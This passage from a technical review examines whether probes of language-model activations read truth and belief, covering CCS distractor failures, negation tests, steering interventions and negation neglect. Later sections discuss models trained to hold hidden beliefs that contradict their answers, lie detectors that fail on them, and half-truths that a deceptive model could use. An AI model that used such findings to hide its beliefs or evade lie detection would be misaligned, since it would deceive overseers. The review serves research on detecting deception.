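In one experiment on film reviews, researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the other half. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. PCA and a clustering method instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS's results varied with its starting point, and many of its probes separated the two words perfectly.

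The added words didn't always hide the answer from the search. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA still found the right answer, and T5-FLAN-XXL was generally less affected by them. Probes trained on labelled answers also continued to work well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, even though it wasn't the most prominent difference.

The researchers also tried a more natural distraction than adding "Banana". They introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. They then added the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and clustering all predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion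 several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could be detecting whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" match, rather than what Alice believes. It is also unclear which answer is right. In the prompt, everyone always copies Alice, so if she thinks a review is positive, "I think it is positive" is arguably a true report of the speaker's opinion, even if the review is hostile.

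Another experiment avoids the matching words by having the probes classify texts that Alice hasn't yet answered questions about. Alice answers questions about a text's topic but always gives the wrong answer for companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, and did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer even for companies, and so did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. This is better evidence than the first Alice experiment that CCS can pick up a character's answers, but only some probes on one model showed the effect.

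### How can a probe for "Banana" have a low loss?

A commenter on the post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues about these results objected that a "Banana" probe shouldn't satisfy CCS. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that outputs 1 for "Banana" gives both a probability of 1. Its consistency loss is then $(1-0)^2=1$, the worst possible. Under the theorem, the probe must output 1 for one text and 0 for the other.

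The reply was that the probe doesn't detect "Banana" by itself but the exclusive-or of the added word and the answer. If we write each of these as 1 or −1, their XOR is again their product, up to sign:

| End of the text | Answer | Added word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

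Suppose the activation has one number for each of the last three columns. Centring the "positive" and "negative" texts separately turns the answer column into zeros but leaves the product unchanged, because the product averages zero within each group. A probe that reads the product gives opposite scores to the two texts in every pair, so its loss is low. The "positive" text gets the high score in "Banana" pairs and the "negative" text gets it in "Shed" pairs, so the averaged prediction is "positive" for every "Banana" question and "negative" for every "Shed" question.

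This explanation requires Chinchilla to represent the product along a separate direction, which the commenter found surprising. One of the researchers said their visualisations supported the explanation, but the paper doesn't include them. Marks later found that linear probes can read many XORs of this kind, which makes the explanation more plausible. The researcher expected that, without the centring, CCS would find the answer word itself in nearly all the experiments.

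The same reply explains why the problem is hard to fix. An answer about a film review is correct when it matches the review's sentiment, so the truth signal that CCS is supposed to find is a product of the answer and the sentiment, just as the unwanted signal is a product of the answer and the added word. If we knew about the added words, we could remove the unwanted signal by centring the "Banana" and "Shed" texts separately. But centring the favourable and unfavourable reviews separately would remove the truth signal in the same way. Without labels, we can't tell which grouping is the distraction.

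*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the difficulty similarly. The centring in CCS removes the most salient difference between the two halves, and the method then assumes that the next most salient difference is knowledge.

### What the researchers concluded

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that existing unsupervised methods are insufficient for discovering a model's knowledge, and that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent. They expect more sophisticated consistency requirements to have the same problem, because a model that predicts human text benefits from representing what different people believe, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. In the post, they are over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for making AI systems safe, and 70% confident that the same is true of the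 wider family of methods based on consistency.

The experiments support the claim about prominence better than the claim about other people's beliefs. The researchers also tried to show that CCS can find the beliefs behind a political stance, but their probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They still thought the hypothesis was probably right, and their possible explanations for the result included a bug and a model that was too weak. Another commenter argued that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to predict human text, has no knowledge separate from that of the people it simulates, so there was none for the search to miss.

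Ordinary changes to a prompt also affected the probes' accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, unsupervised probes for Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. If we don't know the right answers, we have no principled way to choose between such prompts.

### Harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead uses CCS to test whether a model's internal states consistently separate harmful statements from safe ones, and whether that separation holds when the wording or polarity changes.

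Each pair has a harmful statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", and a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The method, Polarity-Aware CCS, adds "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, which makes four texts. A CCS probe gives each text a probability, written $s_Y$ and $s_N$ for the safe statement and $h_Y$ and $h_N$ for the harmful one.

Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $s_Y$ should be close to $h_N$, and $s_N$ close to $h_Y$. Polar Consistency measures how far this fails:

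$$PC=\tfrac12\left[(s_Y-h_N)^2+(s_N-h_Y)^2\right]\cdot\text{sign}(s_Y-h_Y)\cdot\text{sign}(h_N-s_N)$$

The signs make the result negative if the probe prefers one statement after "Yes" but the other after "No". The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements:

$$CI=s_Yh_Y+s_Nh_N$$

The best value of both is 0. The study illustrates them with made-up probabilities:

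| Case | $s_Y$ | $s_N$ | $h_Y$ | $h_N$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The scores don't show which statement the model favours, because swapping the safe and harmful probabilities leaves both unchanged. CCS has the same sign ambiguity. A good score also doesn't guarantee a good probe. If all four probabilities are 0.5, PC has its ideal value of 0, and in the table CI is lowest for the case with no clear preference. The study therefore recommends reading both scores alongside the accuracy at separating safe statements from harmful ones.

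The researchers tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters, including GPT-2, versions of BERT and DeBERTa, three Llama models of 8 billion parameters and four Gemma 2 models. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Models fine-tuned on instructions or on detecting harmful text tended to be more accurate and have better scores than their base versions. In the larger models, the layers with at least 75% accuracy had a median CI of 0.41. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a CI of 0.5, so even these layers were far from the ideal.

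### Replacing "not" with "ttt"

One of the study's datasets has 625 pairs built around negation. The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that only detected "not" would separate them barely better than chance. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless "ttt", so that "Men should not show vulnerability" became "Men should ttt show vulnerability".

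In the larger models, this made the scores much worse, changing PC by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322. By comparison, the changes were 0.030 and 0.073 between the negation dataset and one that also included freely reworded pairs. The researchers conclude that the probe depends on real polarity rather than surface patterns. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* also reports tests with other replacements, such as "moo" and "432". Every replacement lowered accuracy in the Gemma models, while the effects on PC and CI in small models showed no common trend.

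The control does show that the other words in the sentences weren't enough for these probes. But "Men should show vulnerability" isn't a harmful statement, so removing "not" should hurt any detector of harmful or prejudiced text, even one unrelated to what the model believes. The theorem of Farquhar and colleagues implies that a probe for harmfulness can have as low a CCS loss as a probe for truth. Many of the statements are also about what people should do, and it is less clear what it would mean for those to be true.

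Some of the pairs also differ by more than a negation, although the study describes them as strict negations. The safe partner of "Men should not show vulnerability" is "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", and the partner of "Indigenous cultures are not advanced" is "Indigenous cultures are advanced and vibrant". Words like "respected" and "vibrant" could identify the safe statement even after "ttt" has replaced "not". A version of DeBERTa fine-tuned to detect hate speech separated the original statements well and showed almost the same pattern in the control, and these extra words might be why.

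## If truth can be decoded from a negated statement, does the model believe it?

If a probe reliably scores "The city of Paris is not in Japan" above "The city of Paris is not in France", the model's activations contain information about which statement is true. Testing whether the model uses that information requires intervening on the activations. A model could also use the information without believing the statement, for example to work out what an honest character in a story would say.

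### What would a belief have to do?

People's beliefs show in what they do, and economists can pay people to report their beliefs accurately. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the Brier score. Someone who announces a probability $x$ for a statement receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If the person's real probability is $p$, the expected payment is

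$$1-p(1-x)^2-(1-p)x^2$$

This is highest at $x=p$, so honest answers earn the most money. A language model can't receive the money and might not want it, and its behaviour consists almost entirely of text. But researchers can record and change any of its internal states, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to produce its text.

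Critics object that a system trained only to predict text can't believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a training goal doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in many areas as a by-product. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, but they accept that it may not.

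They set out four requirements for calling a representation belief-like. It should be accurate about statements the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation aren't both represented as true. It should be uniform, so that the same method can read it across subjects and kinds of sentence. And the model should use it. Each requirement is a matter of degree, so "Does the model believe this?" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

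The early probes that failed on negated statements were fairly accurate on affirmative ones, but they were neither coherent nor uniform. The general truth direction $t_G$ is more coherent and more uniform, at least for simple statements. But coherence alone doesn't make a probe accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann ran contrast-consistent search on LLaMA 30b with pairs like "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation. The linear probes had a loss of only 0.002 to 0.004, so the two probabilities in a pair nearly always summed to about 1. Yet their accuracy was only 53% to 56%, on a measure that can't go below 50%.

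A probe's probabilities also aren't the model's degrees of confidence. If a contrast-consistent probe gives a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4, its total loss is 0.16. Changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model's information only slightly favours the statement. Probes trained on labels have a related problem, because training penalises the probe, not the language model, for its probabilities.

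### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2 models use the truth directions that probes find. Each prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, correctly labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a third for the model to label. While the model processed the third statement, the researchers either added a probe's direction to the activations over the statement's last word and full stop or subtracted it from them. They scaled the direction so that adding it moved the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

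To measure the effect, let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements, and let $D^*$ be the same quantity after the intervention. For false statements, the effect size is

$$\frac{D^*_{\text{false}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For example, if $D$ is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the intervention raises the latter to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The effect of making true statements look false works the same way. These are the results when the direction is the average true activation minus the average false one:

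| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

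These are large effects for a direction found with statements about cities or numbers and applied to statements about Spanish words. But their size depends heavily on how the researchers find the direction. Logistic regression on the cities data gave a probe that classified the Spanish statements about as well, but in the 13B model its direction had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19. So we can't infer from a probe's accuracy how much the model relies on its direction.

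Including the negated cities made the effect somewhat stronger. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, affirmative cities alone give a direction that is a multiple of $t_G+t_P$, and including the negated cities removes $t_P$. If that description fits these models, $t_P$ adds nothing to the answer even for affirmative statements, where it carries information about truth.

Including "smaller than" had the opposite result in the 13B model. This surprised Marks and Tegmark, because including it also made the probe more accurate. In that model, the directions for "larger" and "smaller" are roughly opposite, so averaging them leaves a short vector. Adding a short vector changes little, which may partly explain the result.

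The row for likely and unlikely endings is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the model uses truth. Its direction comes from text with no facts in it, and its probe classifies true and false statements poorly overall, yet the direction moved the 13B model's labels more than halfway. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable than false ones. So changing a model's answer with a direction doesn't show that the direction represents truth. The test statements were also all affirmative, so this experiment doesn't show what the model uses to judge negated statements.

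### How the preceding sentence matters

A belief should affect other beliefs as well as answers. Someone who comes to believe that four children are playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether truth directions behave like this in two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo 7B.

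They put one statement, the premise, before another, the hypothesis. Some pairs described a picture that the model couldn't see, as in the example about the children. Others came from school science questions, where the premise might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and the hypothesis might be an answer about when its days are shortest. The prompt called each statement "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe read the activation over that word at the end of the hypothesis. These are the average probabilities that a logistic regression probe gave the hypothesis in Llama 2 7B:

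| Premise | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the hypothesis, called correct | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Supports the hypothesis, called incorrect | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Contradicts the hypothesis, called incorrect | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Contradicts the hypothesis, called correct | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The premise shifts the probe's output for the hypothesis a long way in the expected direction. This probe was trained with premises, but on the science questions, one trained on hypotheses alone still gave 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe both did better than chance and was unaffected by the premise. The models may still have a fixed opinion that doesn't depend on the surrounding text, but these probes didn't find one.

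The middle rows show how the probe's reading responds to a denial. If a model relies on the text, denying a supporting premise should leave the hypothesis no more likely than it was without a premise. The model could instead rely on its own assessment of the premise and disregard the denial. Disregarding the denial makes sense for New York, whose location the model probably encodes, but much less sense for an unseen picture, where the model has only the text. The results were roughly the reverse of this, since the denial had a big effect on the science questions and hardly any on the pictures. The picture result may still be reasonable, because a reader who learns that "Four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description might assume that only the number is wrong.

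The probes also responded to irrelevant premises, which is harder to excuse. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters, the probability of the hypothesis still changed, on average by about half as much as with the real premise. For probes trained without premises, the change was often about as large as with the real premise. An unrelated sentence had similar effects. Llama 2 13B wasn't consistently better than the 7B model on these measures. Of the two versions of OLMo, the one trained to follow instructions was more responsive to denials in its later layers. The researchers suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

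They also moved the activations of an affirmed premise along the truth direction towards "false", in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, and those that contradicted it became more probable. The largest change was only about ten percentage points, so the premise's position on the truth direction is probably one of several things that determine the hypothesis's position. Still, this is better evidence of a belief-like role than a changed label would be, because altering the premise also changed how the model represented a different statement.

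### When the answer disagrees with the probe

Several studies since 2023 have found that a probe can recover the truth better than the model's own answers do, for example when Burns and colleagues put absurd questions before UnifiedQA's prompts. Laubrock found a clear case with negated statements, using 748 pairs that each matched a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with a false counterpart. The models had to answer "True" or "False", and Laubrock used the log-odds of the two words as a graded answer for each statement.

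The measure of sensitivity, $d'$, comes from the AUROC:

$$d'=\sqrt2\;z(\text{AUROC})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 0, and a reversed ranking gives a negative value. A perfect ranking would give an infinite $d'$, so Laubrock caps the AUROC just below 1, which makes 4.54 the maximum $d'$ for 748 pairs.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after all training |
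|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base version of OLMo 2 had an AUROC of about 0.71 and base Apertus about 0.27, while the probes scored 1. When the statement came before the question, Apertus's $d'$ fell to −2.13, or an AUROC of about 0.07. Both base models could do the task itself, since they judged affirmative statements about cities almost perfectly. They answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, but a general preference for "False" can't produce a reversed ranking like Apertus's. The Gemma base models are less informative because they put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the two answer words.

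Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of these statements but misread it. The perfect probe scores support this less than they seem to, because Laubrock trained and tested these probes only on negated statements. In such a set, a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting association and reversing the sign, even if the model never combined the association with "not". But if the base models represented only association, probes trained on affirmative statements should have ranked the negated ones almost perfectly backwards. The reversal was incomplete in both models, so they may have partly represented the truth.

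### Where training repaired the answers

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised the $d'$ of the answers to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the maximum in Apertus. To find which layers were responsible, Laubrock built hybrids that joined the lower layers of the base model to the upper layers of the fine-tuned one. Both models have 32 layers. With the first 8 layers from the base model, the hybrids still answered well. With the first 16, they did as badly as the base model or worse ($d'$ of 0.38 and −0.94). The improvement therefore depends mainly on layers 9 to 16, and less on the layers below.

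Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at selected words. From about the middle of the network onward, copying only the activations after the statement (over the instruction to answer with one word, and "Answer:") was enough to repair the answers. OLMo 2 and Apertus differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations over the statement at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying those activations never produced more than 23%, and copying the ones after the statement already produced 96% by layer 10. The statement's share peaked at 19% in Gemma 3 4B and 45% in Gemma 3 12B.

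In OLMo 2, the base model's upper layers did well once they received a better representation of the statement. The same thing happened when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning must have changed how the model encodes a negated statement even before it processes the question. As Laubrock acknowledges, the base model's upper layers were adequate in this case, and fine-tuning changed the representation they received. The OLMo 2 result therefore doesn't fit the simple description "represented but misread", which is more plausible for Apertus.

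The fine-tuning data may explain why the answers improved. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true or false in the data for OLMo 2, and an estimated 2,300 in the data for Apertus, but this search can't show which examples caused the improvement. A separate experiment showed that a small amount of training can change which information a model uses in its answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 news texts correctly labelled as written by a human or an AI. On news texts that weren't in the training data, the $d'$ of the answers was 4.28, compared with −0.30 without the labelled texts. On short chat messages it was −0.58, worse than chance, although a probe trained on the chats could still tell who had written them.

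The model had learned to use cues that identify AI-written news, but these cues give the wrong answer in chats. Its answers on individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the output of a probe that Laubrock trained on news in the original base model. So a model can use information it represents and still be reliably wrong.

### Models with hidden beliefs

It is hard to check whether a probe reads a model's beliefs without knowing independently what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) addressed this with 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney used the reasoning that the models write before answering to verify these beliefs, and showed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

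When 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters were only prompted to lie, all four lie detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a classifier based on the model's output probabilities all did much worse. Only a detector that reads the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). It has this advantage partly because the beliefs were selected for being visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. The trained models are a harder test than statements about cities, where the truth and the model's belief almost always match.

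### Learning from text that denies a claim

The experiments so far put the negation in the prompt. Models also encounter denials in their training text. In 2026, researchers found that models can learn the opposite of what that text says, and called this negation neglect.

The researchers made up six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end warning that the story was false. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large language model, on the documents for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions about its claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

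| Training documents | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true | 92.4% |
| Same, with warnings at the beginning and end | 88.6% |
| Same, with the true facts as well | 39.9% |
| Denial inside the sentence ("did not win"), two claims only | 0% and 7% |

Repeating the warning before and after every sentence about the claim hardly helped. When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the original model's prompt, the belief rate was only 15.3%, so the model could understand the warnings but didn't learn from them in training. The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. Other labels failed too. Training on documents that described the claims as fiction, or as having a 3% probability of being true, raised a smaller Qwen model's belief rate from 12% to over 97%.

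The proposed explanation is that training favours solutions in which the model represents the claim as true. To test this, the researchers trained the smaller model on documents with repeated warnings about the claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, together with 150 questions whose answers didn't support the claim. This model learned to predict the documents as well as one trained without the questions, while still denying the claim. But when the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the belief rate quickly rose. The model can therefore fit the documents equally well while treating the claim as false, but it doesn't keep doing so when trained on the documents alone. The researchers don't know what causes this bias.

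It is unclear how far this applies to a model's original training. Models identify Harry Potter as fictional, although the novels contain no statement that he is. But many other documents describe him as a character, which might prevent the effect. The experiments also trained only a small set of added weights instead of the entire model. Varying the size of that set made little difference, but training all the weights might.

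For reading beliefs, the gap between 15.3% and 88.6% matters most. A probe that correctly judges "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres" in a prompt shows how the model handles that sentence, not what it would learn from a thousand documents that deny the claim. The belief rate isn't a direct measure of belief either, since it counts answers and depends on the kind of question. One of the two claims tested with a denial inside the sentence was that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, is a dentist. After training on many statements that he is not, the model denied it in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" in fill-in-the-blank questions, which accounted for the 7% in the table. The researchers attribute this to an association between the name and dentistry, and the rate fell to 1.6% when they stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry. A probe that detected this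 association would indicate that the model believes Holloway is a dentist, even though the model's open-ended answers deny it.

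## How should a probe be tested before its reading of negated statements is trusted?

Suppose we test a probe on 900 affirmative statements and 100 negated ones, with half of each kind true. It gets all the affirmative statements right and all the negated ones wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. With 500 statements of each kind, the same probe would score 50%, no better than guessing.

Switching to AUROC doesn't help. Suppose the probe gives a high score to every statement that pairs a city with its own country and a low score to the rest. Its AUROC is then 0.90 on the first set and 0.5 on the second, counting ties as half. A test set drawn from Azaria and Mitchell's sentences would also have hidden the failure, because few of them contained a negation.

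### Four equal groups

The remedy is to test equal numbers of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements, and to report each group separately. The table gives the accuracy of five imaginary probes, each of which follows one rule perfectly:

| The probe says "true" if the statement... | True, affirmative | False, affirmative | True, negated | False, negated | Average |
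|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is true | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| is true and has no "not" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| pairs a city with its own country | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| has no "not" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| is any statement at all | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last three rules are different but have the same average score. Reporting affirmative and negated statements separately would identify the rule about cities and countries, but the two rules below it would both still score 50% on each kind of statement. Distinguishing those two requires a separate score for each of the four groups.

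Low accuracy in one group can come from a direction that ranks statements badly or from a cut-off in the wrong place. Bürger and colleagues found both problems in their detector. Its errors on statements about cities came from the cut-off alone. On statements about inventors, such as "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", the direction failed to separate true from false, though the model may not know where Sundback lived. A test should therefore also report the AUROC within each polarity and over all four groups together. If it is high within each polarity but low over all four groups, affirmative and negated statements need different cut-offs.

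### New topics, layers and wordings

A probe can also score well by recognising facts from its training data. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) guard against this by keeping all statements about the same pair of names in the same part of the data. If "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is in the training set, its negation can't be in the test set. This split isn't enough if the probe relies on a feature that correlates with truth only for cities, so researchers should also hold out whole topics.

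Researchers should also test the probe at several layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that a probe trained on affirmative statements can score false negated statements above true ones in early layers, but rank them correctly in later layers. Researchers should choose the layer using one set of statements and report the result on another, because the best of 32 layers will look good partly by luck on the statements used to choose it.

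Probes can also fail when the wording changes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) made superficial changes to statements and found that the AUROC of probes fell as the statements' perplexity rose. Perplexity is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) studied medical questions and found that negation and a change in the source of the text caused real failures, while a change of register, meaning how formal or technical the language is, left the truth direction largely intact.

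### Opposites, double negation and invented cities

A probe that passes the four-group test may still have learned something about the word "not" rather than about truth. Statements with opposite words, such as "larger than" and "smaller than", test for this because they don't contain "not". Including both phrases also reveals a probe that only detects whether the first number is larger.

Double negation catches an error that the four groups can't. If $a$ is again 1 when the city and country go together and −1 when they don't, the truth of a statement with $n$ negations is

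$$t=a\times(-1)^n$$

A probe should be tested on double negations as well as single ones. Suppose a probe reverses its verdict on the city and country once if a sentence contains any number of "not"s. It is right about all four groups, whose sentences contain at most one "not", but it calls "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" false. Single negations are still needed, because a probe that ignores "not" gets this sentence right. The test should also include "It is the case that Paris is not in France", since a probe might fail because the added phrase is long and unusual. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues and by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used only single negations.

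The test set should include statements that the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote such statements using invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled them "neither". A probe with only two labels has to classify them as true or false, and if it does so confidently, its confidence doesn't depend on the model having relevant information.

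The right label is less obvious for the negated versions. Most cities are outside any given country, so a model that has never encountered Staakess could reasonably treat "Staakess is not located in Marbate" as probably true. I expect even a good probe to disagree with some of these labels, so I would report the results for negated "neither" statements separately.

### Irrelevant words and direct questions

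An unsupervised probe can end up detecting irrelevant words such as "Banana" and "Shed" instead of truth, so a test should include word pairs unrelated to truth. One version adds either word at random to the statements in all four groups, which should not change the probe's classifications. Another builds a direction from the irrelevant pair in the same way that the researchers built theirs from "not". If the "Banana" minus "Shed" direction separates true from false statements about as well as theirs, there is no reason to attribute their result to negation.

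Finally, the probe should be compared with simply asking the model. If the model's answers are as accurate as the probe, the probe adds little unless we have reason to distrust the answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that common two-way probes did worse than asking in some settings. They also found that models tended to overuse one answer ("false", for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct) and that small changes to the instructions could alter the results, so the comparison should use several wordings of the instructions.

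*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that asking the model was less robust to unusual text than probing it. The standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.64 for the model's own judgement, −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a non-linear one. With one predictor, a standardised slope equals the correlation, so these figures show how consistently AUROC fell as perplexity rose, not how many points it lost.

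### Bürger and colleagues' classifier

Bürger and colleagues call their detector TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. Training has four steps:

1. Find the general truth direction, $t_G$, from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Use logistic regression to find a polarity direction, $k$, that runs from negated to affirmative statements.
3. Project each activation onto $t_G$ and $k$, which reduces its 4,096 numbers to two.
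4. Train a second logistic regression on those two numbers to predict truth.

The last step learns two weights and a constant, and the detector calls a statement true when

$$w_1(t_G\cdot a)+w_2(k\cdot a)+b>0$$

where $a$ is now the statement's activation. If $w_1$ is positive, this is the same as requiring

$$t_G\cdot a>-\frac{w_2(k\cdot a)+b}{w_1}$$

The right-hand side depends on $k\cdot a$, so the cut-off along $t_G$ can differ between affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ is not used.

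They compared TTPD with three other methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression used the whole activation. Mass-mean probing is Marks and Tegmark's difference between the average true and average false activations, to which Bürger and colleagues added a learned cut-off. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) used each statement and its negation as a pair. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across 20 to 100 training runs on different random samples of the training data:

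| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 84.8 ± 6.4% |
| "Larger than" | 98 ± 1% | 90 ± 15% | not given | not given |
| "Smaller than" | 99 ± 1% | 92 ± 11% | not given | not given |
| Replies in role-play | 93.8 ± 1.5% | 79 ± 8% | 90.5 ± 1.5% | 73 ± 12% |

Logistic regression did as well as TTPD on unseen topics, where the statements had the same form as the training data. TTPD did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. It also did better than logistic regression and CCS on statements joined by "and" or "or", and its accuracy was only a few points lower on German statements than on English ones.

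The spreads matter as much as the averages. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an average of 90% with a standard deviation of 15 points means some runs of logistic regression did very badly on "larger than". Someone who trained the probe once might have concluded that it handled opposites perfectly, or hardly at all.

Mass-mean probing comes close to TTPD, and the mathematics explains why. If every dataset has as many true statements as false ones, the averages of the datasets cancel and

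$$\mu^+-\mu^-=2t_G$$

The two methods then use the same direction, and TTPD adds only a cut-off that depends on polarity. The cut-off seems to add about two points on unseen topics and three on the role-play. Most of the improvement over logistic regression must come from using averages to find the direction.

### Lies told in role-play

The role-play result is the closest to practical lie detection, but its 93.8% accuracy covers only half of the replies. The researchers gave the model 26 scenarios, each in one version with an incentive to lie and one without, and generated four replies to each version. One of them sorted the 208 replies by hand, and the accuracy figure includes only the 104 that were clearly truthful or clearly lies.

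| Replies | Number | TTPD | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly truthful | 55 | 97 ± 3% | 91 ± 6% |
| Clear lies | 49 | 91 ± 4% | 57 ± 26% |
| Ambiguous, but more truthful | 23 | 85 ± 2% | 73 ± 16% |
| Ambiguous, but more of a lie | 18 | 59 ± 3% | 68 ± 16% |
| Neither, or off topic | 63 | not scored | not scored |

TTPD's accuracy over all 145 scored replies is about 88%. It is least accurate on ambiguous lies, such as an estate agent's admission of "a minor issue with termites about a year ago" when the house has termites now. Half-truths like this would be useful to a deceptive model.

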